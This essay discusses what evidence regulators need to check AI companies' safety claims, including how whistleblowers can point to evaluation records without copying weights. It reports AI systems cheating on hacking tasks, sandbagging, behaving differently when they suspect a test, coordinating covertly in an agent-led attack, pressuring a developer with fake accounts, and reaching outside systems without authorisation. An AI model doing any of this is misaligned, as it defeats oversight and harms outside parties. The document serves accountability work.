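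A company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. During the gap, an employee could have honestly reported that the safeguards were on. The settings file might have contained the same error, and only a log of what the classifier screened could have exposed it.

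### A setup error in AISI's hardest test

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

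AISI's technical report disclosed a mistake in the network's router. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the mistake let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines that faced outward. Both Astra models still had no passwords for the network, but they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that they can break into a well-defended company from outside.

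That makes the result strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, and weaker evidence that they can get the foothold themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It still thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

Some other conditions made the task easier. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were responding, and AISI had disabled a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The lack of internet access and human help made the task harder, and AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

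The time taken depends on which run is reported. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took 15.4 hours. Constantin also reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the results don't describe the product that customers use.

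An employee who had seen only the line "Zero Energy: 12/12" could have described it accurately and still misled a regulator. One more sentence, stating that the models started with extra access because of a router mistake, would have prevented this without any need to copy the transcripts.

### Whether 24 percent is above 20 percent

The engineer's model solved 12 of 50 tasks, but it might have solved 9 or 15 of another 50 tasks of the same kind. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the result. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

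One common formula is the Wilson interval. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of tasks and *z* as 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

An observed rate of 0.24 on 50 tasks gives (0.278 ± 0.124) ÷ 1.077, or about 14 to 37 percent. The limit of 20 percent is well inside that range. A model with a true rate of exactly 20 percent would solve 12 or more of 50 tasks about 29 percent of the time. The company would need about 400 tasks to distinguish 24 percent from 20 percent at this level of confidence.

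Whether this uncertainty helps the company depends on what it promised. The engineer's company has a framework that forbids release when the model "scores above 20 percent on the test", so a score of 24 percent is over the limit even if chance raised it. The uncertainty would matter if the framework instead forbade release when the model "can solve more than 20 percent of tasks of this kind", because that limit applies to the model's underlying ability, and the score alone wouldn't show whether the model had exceeded it.

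Even under the first wording, the fact that the interval includes 20 percent isn't a complete defence, because the state only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. That is a lower standard than a scientist would apply. If we assume that every possible success rate was equally likely before the test, 12 successes in 50 give about a 79 percent chance that the true rate is above 20 percent. A court might not accept that assumption, and the company could present other tests with lower results.

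The more impressive results from AISI are also uncertain. By the Wilson formula, 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 76 percent. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 runs, which gives intervals of about 11 to 60 percent and 31 to 83 percent. These intervals overlap so much that the scores alone are weak evidence that the newer version was better at that task.

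An interval accounts only for chance variation, not for whether the successes were genuine. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of a METR study of four AI companies, gives the share of successes on hard tasks that involved cheating as 16 percent. If two of the engineer's 12 successes involved cheating, the corrected score would be 10 of 50, or exactly 20 percent, which isn't above the limit. Someone would have to read the 12 transcripts to find out. The company couldn't assume that the lower score cleared the model, because a model that breaks into the scoring software to get the answer has also demonstrated a hacking skill.

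### When the company reports a different number

Suppose the company's internal page records a score of 24 percent, but the summary it publishes at release gives 15 percent. The regulator can compare the two documents and use their dates to check whether the company had the higher score when it published the lower one. It can do this without working out the model's true ability.

The company can't have got its published figure of 15 percent from a single attempt at each of the same 50 tasks, because 15 percent of 50 is 7.5. It might have averaged several attempts, used different tasks, tested an earlier version of the model or turned the safeguards on. Each of these would leave a record that the regulator can request. If the company can't produce one, the mismatch is strong evidence of a misleading statement, even without rerunning the test.

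A company can also mislead by publishing a real score and leaving out the others. A model with a true success rate of 24 percent has nearly a one-in-three chance of scoring 20 percent or less on any one set of 50 tasks. If the company tries five different sets and reports only the lowest score, the chance of meeting a 20 percent limit rises to about 85 percent. The published score would still match an internal record. To detect this, a regulator needs a list of every run, including abandoned ones. An employee can help by reporting how many runs there were and when they took place.

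Not every mismatch is deliberate. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey asked about the use of AI in research, and METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but agreed, on the basis of other evidence, that the risk was very low. On that evidence, a regulator would have been wrong to treat the miscount as proof of dishonesty or danger.

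The public and private versions of a later Anthropic report, from August 2026, differed less obviously. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

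The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, unlike recording 24 percent and reporting 15, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

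METR reached these conclusions from records and interviews, without asking to try the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern would be a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator, which could examine it in confidence.

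### Models that suspect a test

Some evaluations measure behaviour, such as whether a model will break a rule when that would help it finish a task. A good result is weaker evidence of safe behaviour if the model identifies the situation as a likely test, because it may behave differently when it identifies the situation as real.

Suppose a company tests a new model in 1,000 scenarios where it could break a rule, and it never does. The company's previous model broke the rule in 200 of the same scenarios. But in 960 of the scenarios, the new model's written reasoning mentions that the situation might be a test.

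Only the other 40 show how the new model behaves when it doesn't mention that it might be in a test. Even with no misconduct in those 40, the Wilson interval for the true rate extends to about 9 percent. The model might also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without writing it down.

The improvement may still be real, since better training could both reduce misconduct and make a model better at recognising tests. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model tested. They had access to much of the same evidence, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report*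 (2026) for August lists as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

Cotra, a METR researcher, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the tests of their behaviour. Cotra adds that companies don't usually make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. A regulator can't check a claim like "our model is well behaved" against a single number on a results page, as it could with "15 percent".

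To assess claims about a model's behaviour, a regulator needs the transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, as well as the score. The regulator can then compare scenarios in which the model mentioned being tested with those in which it didn't. When the model suspected a test, bad results keep more of their value than good ones, because a model that breaks the rules when it suspects someone is watching gives little reason to trust it unwatched. However, the model may have thought the situation was a game, which its reasoning could also show.

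### Public summaries and internal versions

METR staff also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

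Access to an internal version matters because a summary can leave out important details even when its conclusion is accurate. Anthropic's public sentence about the factor of 2, for example, omitted the company's doubts.

An employee's letter, like a company's report, can be too vague to assess. "The monitoring missed some cases" could describe a trivial lapse or an alarming one, and the reader needs to see at least one of the cases to tell which.

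Anthropic itself supplied the internal reports for METR's reviews, so those reviews don't show that employees should send the originals. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the misalignment review but made no redactions. A regulator with compulsory power can demand the internal version of a report if it knows that one exists, and an employee can tell it that in one sentence.

Companies' redactions don't always conceal something important. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator can't tell in advance whether a redaction conceals something important, so it has to compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

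Sometimes the company doesn't know what its own records contain. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

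No score would have revealed the fourth incident, and Anthropic's July account would have been incomplete even if everyone involved was honest. The search that found the incident began because an outsider was going to receive the records. A regulator's demand for records could prompt a similar search. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so it may have been worth asking for that partner's records too.

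### When the number and its location are enough

If an employee alleges that a company ignored or misreported its own result, the regulator can start with the score and where the company recorded it. The engineer could write: "On 3 March, the version we released on 9 March solved 12 of 50 tasks, with safeguards off and one attempt per task. The evaluation team keeps the results page and the transcripts." If the engineer also gave the page's title, the Attorney General could demand the page, the settings and the committee's memo, and compare them with the framework. The Attorney General would not need the 50 transcripts right away unless the company disputed the score.

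If the company published a different number, the engineer should give both numbers and say where each appears. If it left a result out, the name and date of the missing run are more useful than a general claim that the company "hid bad results". A screenshot of the page would make the letter more persuasive, but it would show only what the page displayed that day.

The regulator needs the raw outputs when the dispute is about what the score means:

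- The company argues that some of the successes were cheats, or that a setup error made the test too easy.
- The regulator suspects that the model failed because it refused, ran out of time or had broken tools.
- The company relies on good behaviour in tests that the model may have recognised.
- The model may have caused real harm during the test.

In these cases, a handful of transcripts from an employee would be a poor substitute for the full set, because the regulator couldn't tell how the employee had chosen them. The regulator should demand every transcript from the named run, along with the settings and the score for each task. Transcripts of hacking can contain working attacks, so specialists may prefer to read them at the company's offices. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked this way at OpenAI.

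The employee can help a specialist review the transcripts much faster by giving the task numbers of two or three revealing ones and describing what happens in them. If the employee remembers that the model solved task 31 by finding the answer file instead of breaking into the server, the specialist can check that transcript first.

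## Model weights

The transcripts of a hacking test show what a model did on 50 tasks. If the company and the regulator disagree about what the model would do on other tasks, someone may have to run it again, which requires its weights or access to a computer that holds them.

A language model turns text into numbers and uses its weights to transform them through many layers of arithmetic. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who opened the files would see rows of small decimals and couldn't tell by reading them whether the model can write a virus.

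To run the model, a regulator also needs software that matches the model's design, the right settings and expensive hardware. Just holding a terabyte of weights would take at least six AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

Even with the weights, the regulator would not be running the product that customers use, because a company adds instructions, filters and monitoring that are separate from the weights. OpenAI says that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the Hugging Face attack ran without the filters and with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

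Weights also don't show what people decided or what the staff knew. The file is the same whether or not a committee approved its release, so the engineer's allegation doesn't depend on the weights.

### Disputes about the model itself

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access provides the model's outputs and some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding records, such as code, training data and internal test results. The paper also includes the ability to train the model further in white-box access.

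Critics of black-box audits mainly object that testers can find inputs that cause a failure but can't try every input, so they can't prove that no input would cause it. Cen and Alur (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible, and researchers have since asked which questions require more than black-box access.

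Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small auditing programs and varied each one's access to the audited model, number of queries and computing power. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and computing helped more than access to the model's internals. Access to internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. In detecting lies by four large language models, most of the improvement came from access to a single internal layer. The first two results come from small models built for the experiment, so they may not hold for the largest models.

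For a regulator, the model itself is likely to be the main evidence in four kinds of dispute.

If the regulator alleges that a model can do something dangerous, black-box access is usually enough, provided the company turns off the safeguards, because one repeatable success proves the allegation. A company's claim that its model can't do something is much harder to confirm. Casper and colleagues point out that developers train models to suppress harmful abilities, and that further training on a few examples can bring them back. A tester who can only query the model may never find such an ability, so checking the company's claim calls for permission to train the model further.

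Someone could train a model to behave normally unless its instructions contain a secret phrase. If the phrase is four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester checking a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. White-box access offers other ways to search. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. But an employee who knows the phrase can put it in a letter, and anyone with black-box access can then test it.

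A model may deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of them to sandbag, and a second team try to identify which ones did. The second team could not do so reliably. Outputs alone were a poor guide when a model had learned to imitate a weaker one. Measurements of the models' internals were more promising but raised false alarms. Training on one correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. A regulator that suspects sandbagging should therefore ask for access that lets it train the model as well as query it.

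Black-box access can raise doubt about which version of a model the company released, but it can seldom settle the question. A tester asks the public service and a reference copy the same questions many times and compares the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't match those from the published weights.

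A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own settings, such as how randomly the model picks words, and often don't document them. A test that doesn't account for this will mistake an ordinary setting for fraud. A test can also miss a real swap if the provider sends only a few requests to a cheaper model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that providers continually change how they run a model while still considering it the same model, and that methods for telling models apart typically miss these changes. An odd result is a good reason to demand the company's deployment log, which should show which file was running and with what settings, while white-box access would add little.

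### What a root-cause investigation needs

After an incident, a regulator may need to know why a model misbehaved as well as what it did. An agent that deletes a log may be hiding something, or it may have misread an instruction to tidy up. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that such an action is not enough to show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who have looked further into worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. One way to check is to run the model again with clearer instructions and see whether it still deletes the log.

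METR proposed a fuller investigation in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks outside researchers need. The table compares that list with the access METR and Redwood's investigators later had at OpenAI, and with the access an employee's copy of the weights would provide.

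| Access on METR's list | What the investigators had | What copied weights would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that led the attack | The model, if the regulator can get it running |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps | Nothing |
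| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Nothing |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope | Nothing |
| Retraining experiments that leave out parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope | Nothing without the data, code and computers |

METR treats the retraining experiments as an extra for especially thorough investigations. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

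Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and that the company said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators instead reconstructed the attack from transcripts. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts could give hints about that, but the direct way to find out is to test the model in those circumstances.

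The weights would do little to answer the questions about training. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new message board in July ran on a model that had trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. The model may have learned then to look for ways to contact other agents. To test this, someone could train the model again without the runs from that period and check whether the new version still does this. Only OpenAI has the data, the code and the record of which runs to leave out, and few regulators could pay for the computing.

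If an employee knows that a model trained during those weeks, that fact is more useful to an investigator than the terabyte, because the investigator can then test a specific explanation and knows which training logs to demand.

### Access without a copy

A regulator can examine a model while the weights stay on the company's machines.

| Method | What the regulator can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
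| Ordinary interface | Send inputs and read outputs | The company controls which model answers |
| Research interface | Measure internals and train the model further, without downloading it | Hard to build, and some measurements can help a person reconstruct the weights |
| Supervised work on company premises | Use any method the company's computers allow | Depends on the company's staff and equipment |
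| File fingerprint | Confirm that two files are identical | Reveals nothing about how the model behaves |

Casper and colleagues call the research interface "de facto white-box" access, because testers can run any analysis they like but can't copy the weights. In one version, testers write and debug their experiments on a mock model provided by the company, then submit them for the company to run on the real one. This could suit a small government office, which would not need its own advanced chips.

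Inspections on company premises have precedents in more dangerous industries. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that could make similar visits to AI companies acceptable: accounts that expire automatically, escorts, document rooms, and a record of every file a visitor opens.

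They also suggest matching the depth of access to the stakes. Black-box access and basic information might be enough for a minor update. A model with much greater abilities might call for grey-box access and substantial information, and white-box access might be right when the decision to release depends on the result. They believe these levels correspond to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice, which doesn't define "appropriate".

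Voluntary testing has often fallen well short of this. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside access depends on the developer's discretion and that access to internals is still highly limited. The European AI Office, by contrast, can compel access, including to weights. California's investigative powers were not written with models in mind, and an order to hand over documents or things is poorly suited to running experiments. But once the state has sued, California's rules for civil lawsuits let it demand to inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronically stored information.

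A regulator who tests a model through an ordinary interface has to trust the company, which could send the questions to a safer model. A fingerprint of the weights can help. This is a short code, typically 64 characters long, that a program called a hash function computes from a file of any size. Identical files always give the same code, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights, so an employee can reveal the code without revealing the model.

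Suppose the engineer's company claims that the model it released on 9 March wasn't the one that failed the hacking test on 3 March. If the results page and the release log give the same fingerprint, that defence fails. If the fingerprints differ, the company may have retrained the model in those six days, or it may only have converted the weights to a more compact format, which changes the file but barely changes the model's behaviour. Either process would leave a log that the Attorney General could request. The engineer can help by copying the 64-character fingerprint from the results page into the letter.

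A matching fingerprint shows that the company kept the right file, but not that the file produced a particular answer. To establish that, officials could watch the company load the file and then run their tests on the same machine.

The regulator can download the weights of openly released models. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models whose details companies have at least partly published, which lets users test them independently. An employee could still help by describing what the company didn't publish, such as the training data, the internal test results or an earlier version that behaved worse.

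### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University drove two of its models on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The researchers had no access to the software and hadn't set out to find cheating.

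Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software, after US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Researchers in Germany and California later analysed copies of the engine software available outside the company and found the code responsible, which compared the distance a car had covered over time with the pattern of an official test.

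The road tests, a form of black-box access, were enough to show that something was wrong. The code showed how the scheme worked but not which managers had approved it, so prosecutors needed internal records and testimony. The regulators never depended on an employee smuggling out the software.

A regulator could copy the Volkswagen road test by putting a model in situations that don't resemble an evaluation. Analysing the model's weights afterwards would probably be harder than analysing Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote as instructions that other engineers could follow. Weights are produced by training, and current methods of interpreting them are unreliable. An AI company might also be able to delete the evidence, because it may hold every copy of an unreleased model. Volkswagen could not quietly get rid of cars that were already on public roads.

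### If the company might delete the model

The view that employees never need to supply weights is hardest to defend when the company may destroy or alter the only copies. For example, an employee might learn that in three days the company will delete an unreleased model that behaved alarmingly in a test.

The employee can report the planned deletion, the model's fingerprint, where the company stores the model, and the instructions that produced the behaviour. The regulator can then demand that the company preserve the model. If the company retrains the model and presents the new version as the old one, its fingerprint won't match the one the employee reported. If the company keeps the original, testers can start with the instructions in the employee's report.

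A company can preserve a dangerous model without running it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved the saved versions of its internal model and related models into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. To an outsider, this could look like destroying evidence. Lists of the versions' digital fingerprints from before and after the move would help a regulator check that every version survived.

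But the company may have deleted every copy of the weights before the regulator demands them, leaving nothing to compare with the fingerprint. Transcripts may still prove what the model did in the test, and storage logs may prove that someone deleted it, but without the weights nobody can find out what else it was capable of. An employee's copy would then be the best evidence available on that question, so weights could be useful in some cases.

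Even that copy would need support from the company's records, because the company could accuse the employee of planting the behaviour. A small team can train a model to hide its abilities or respond to a password, as Taylor and colleagues did. To show that the copy was genuine, the regulator would need a fingerprint of the weights that the company had recorded before the deletion.

The employee also has to decide whether to copy the weights without knowing if the company will go through with the deletion or has a backup. The risk to the public begins as soon as the weights leave the company's control. The copy has none of the company's filters or monitoring, whoever obtains it can train away its remaining refusals, and nobody can recall it once it spreads. An employee who expects a deletion should send the fingerprint and the date to the regulator at once and leave the weights where they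 are, even though a few disputes about what a model could do will then never be settled.

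## What a description must contain to replace the material

If employees leave models and files where they are, a regulator needs a description it can act on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting staff give high-level accounts of possible violations, plus information that helps someone investigate further. Staff could not digitally transfer models, data or code, except through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

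Baker and colleagues write about agreements between states that don't trust each other. Two rivals might agree to test every powerful model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its own models. Baker and colleagues think that states may accept a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate, unlike spying, and let employees talk privately with foreign inspectors. States would find these talks much harder to accept if the inspectors could leave with a copy of the model.

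California isn't building a rival model, so a company has less reason to fear that the state will steal its work. But the state can subpoena the file, so it needs an employee's copy less than a treaty inspector would. Inspectors would meet staff regularly and could ask about anything unclear, whereas the engineer may send one letter and never speak to an official. The letter therefore has to contain more than an interview would.

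Baker and colleagues exclude models, data and code, but don't explain whether an email or a committee's minutes would count as data. They are also unsure how well any whistleblower programme would work if a company or state let only a few loyal people know about a violation.

### The parts of a pointer

To make a description usable in place of the record, an employee should state which duty is at issue, what happened and when, how they know, and what would prove them wrong. They should also give the record's title or run number, the system that holds it, its custodian, and how long it will last.

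The duty is often the easiest part to describe, because the company has published it. The engineer can copy the relevant sentence from the safety framework and give the date of that version.

An allegation that includes a date is much harder to answer with a general assurance. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about an incident in which its agents had hijacked a German website. Outside researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew about the incident by June and had taken steps to cut off access. The office cited that month in a question, then asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this. OpenAI could dispute the date or decline to answer, but it couldn't easily claim the question was unclear. An employee who knew the exact day could have made the question more specific.

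A run number identifies the record better than a title, because testing software usually gives each run its own number or code, which stays the same if someone renames the results page. The engineer should name the system that holds it as colleagues would, such as "the evaluation team's shared drive". The letter should leave out network addresses and passwords, since the company itself will retrieve the file.

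If the engineer doesn't know who keeps a record, a job title is enough. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff likely to know about different violations. Researchers who worked on a model may notice a false claim about its test results, while the people who run the computing clusters may know about an undeclared training run. Finance and procurement staff may know about an undeclared data centre because they handled the purchases. The engineer can use the same reasoning to suggest whom to ask. For example, the team that runs the servers should know which version of the model customers are using.

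Writers should separate what they saw from what they heard and what they worked out, because an official would treat these very differently. "The committee never approved this" might mean that the engineer read the minutes, that a committee member mentioned it at lunch, or that the engineer looked for an approval and found none.

A regulator that knows how long each record is expected to last can decide what to protect first. If a page will disappear in April and the minutes will last for years, officials can immediately demand the page's preservation and take longer over the rest.

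The company will raise any innocent explanation it has, so the regulator is better off checking such explanations before suing. Employees may be reluctant to explain what would prove them wrong because doing so seems to weaken the complaint. But an engineer who has thought about innocent explanations can more easily show that the report has a reasonable basis, which the law requires for protection.

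### The engineer's report, written twice

An angry first draft of the engineer's letter might read:

> The company released a new model even though it did badly on a hacking test. Management cares more about beating competitors than about following its own safety rules. I have seen the proof, and I urge you to investigate before someone gets hurt.

An official wouldn't know from this description which model, test or rule the engineer meant. Every sentence may still be true, and the Attorney General could probably subpoena records based on it. "Did badly on a hacking test" could even mean that the model was poor at hacking, which is the opposite of the problem. The claim about management's motives gives the official nothing to look up.

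With pointers, the letter is longer and calmer:

> Section 4 of the company's safety framework, dated 10 January, forbids releasing any model that scores above 20 percent on the company's hacking test until extra safeguards are in place and the Release Committee has approved them. On 3 March, the new model solved 12 of 50 tasks, or 24 percent, with safeguards off. The company began selling access to it on 9 March. The score is on a page titled "Cyber results, March candidate", for run C-118, on the evaluation team's shared drive. That team also keeps the settings file. The committee's secretary keeps its minutes and a signed form for each release. I read the results page myself, but I have not seen the minutes. Two colleagues who normally install new safeguards told me that nobody had asked them to. The evaluation team will overwrite the results page when it tests the next model, probably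 around 20 April. I would be wrong if the committee approved working safeguards before 9 March, if the company changed section 4 before then, or if the model on sale is not the version in run C-118.

The engineer has not attached or quoted any internal document, apart from a page title. An official could use the letter to draft this request:

1. Every version of the safety framework in force between 1 January and 31 March, with the date of each change.
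2. A list of every hacking test the company ran on any model between 1 February and 31 March, including abandoned runs.
3. The results page, settings file and score for each task from every run on that list.
4. The Release Committee's agendas, minutes and approval forms for the same period, and its forms for the three releases before it.
5. Records that show which version of the model the company began selling on 9 March, and which safeguards were active that day.
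6. Any request for an exception to section 4, and the reply.

The official would also send a preservation demand covering all of these records, with a specific instruction to save earlier versions of results pages.

Items 1 and 5 come from the engineer's last paragraph. If the company did change its framework in February, the state will learn this from the first batch of records instead of from the company's lawyers in court. Item 4 is a request for earlier forms for comparison.

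The request doesn't mention run C-118 or the title of its page, so the official can use those details to check the answer. If the company's list skips from C-117 to C-119, the state knows the list is incomplete. Requesting only run C-118 would have made that check impossible and warned the company that someone had identified the page.

A preservation letter shows how officials write when they have only press reports to work from. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) and its counterparts in fourteen other states asked OpenAI to preserve records about the attack on Hugging Face. They listed eleven categories, each beginning "All materials relating in any way to". One covered any policy or practice for the safety of any evaluation of OpenAI's models, and the last covered materials about any staff who knew about the other ten subjects.

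Such breadth makes sense in a preservation letter, because the company only has to keep the records and the officials couldn't yet know which ones mattered. They had read that an agent "left notes apparently for future versions of itself", so they asked OpenAI to preserve any such notes. A request limited to those notes might have missed most of the message board that METR and Redwood's investigators described later that month.

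The same wording would work badly in a demand to hand over records. OpenAI would have to decide what "relating in any way" meant across billions of logs, and the states would have to search everything it sent. If the employee's report shows clearly where to look, a regulator can request far less. It should still request somewhat more than the employee described, as in items 2 and 3, because the employee may have seen only part of the problem.

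### What the details reveal about the writer

The details that save a regulator time can also help the company work out who wrote the letter.

| Part of the pointer | What it saves the regulator | What it may reveal about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Working out whether it has authority | Nothing, if the promise is public |
| Event and date | Searching months of records | Little, unless few people knew |
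| Title or run number | Arguing about which record it wants; it can also test whether the answer is complete | That the writer could open the page |
| System | A round of questions about where to look | The writer's team, if few others use the system |
| Custodian | Interviewing the wrong people | Whom the writer works with |
| How the writer knows | Guessing how reliable the claim is | Often the writer's identity |
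| How long the record will last | Losing a record while it deals with others | That the writer knows the team's schedule |
| What would disprove the claim | Pursuing a case with an innocent explanation | Which records the writer hasn't seen |

A company is most likely to identify the writer by combining details. Many people work on a large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. Suppose 300 people worked on the engineer's model. Sixty of them can open the results page, and 25 know how the committee files its forms, but only six belong to both groups. If one of those six had asked two colleagues about the missing safeguards, the company could identify that person as the writer.

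The sentence about the conversation with the two colleagues is therefore the riskiest in the letter. The engineer could leave it out, since officials can ask the company which safeguards were active, or put everything about how they know on a separate page and ask the official not to repeat it. It is also best to leave out the date the engineer read the results page, because the company may log who opens each page. The case depends on when the company ran the test, and the engineer can keep a private note of when they saw the result.

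This is a real disadvantage of pointers. The vague first draft protects the engineer better than the precise one, although it is much less likely to help officials find evidence. Copying a document would usually be riskier, because the copy may contain traces of who downloaded it. Officials can reduce the risk by asking for broad groups of records, as in the request above, and by not sending the request soon after the engineer has asked awkward questions at work.

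### The employee as interpreter

An employee can also tell a regulator what the records mean and what is missing from them. Someone who had worked with the agents in the Hugging Face attack might have corrected METR and Redwood's misreading of "PHASEONE" in a minute.

Suppose the company answers the state's request with a single run from March, C-121, in which the model solved 9 of 50 tasks, or 18 percent, well below the limit. The official notices that C-118 is missing and asks the engineer about the difference between the two runs. The engineer explains that the team repeated the test on 6 March after cutting the time for each task from two hours to thirty minutes. The official now knows to ask who ordered the change and why. Without the engineer, the official might have accepted the lower score or accused the company of inventing it.

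Baker and colleagues say an inspector can ask an employee either to check the company's claims or to provide facts that should match them. Both methods can work even if the employee doesn't know that anyone has broken a rule. For example, an engineer may remember that a training run lasted three months without knowing that the company declared a run of one month.

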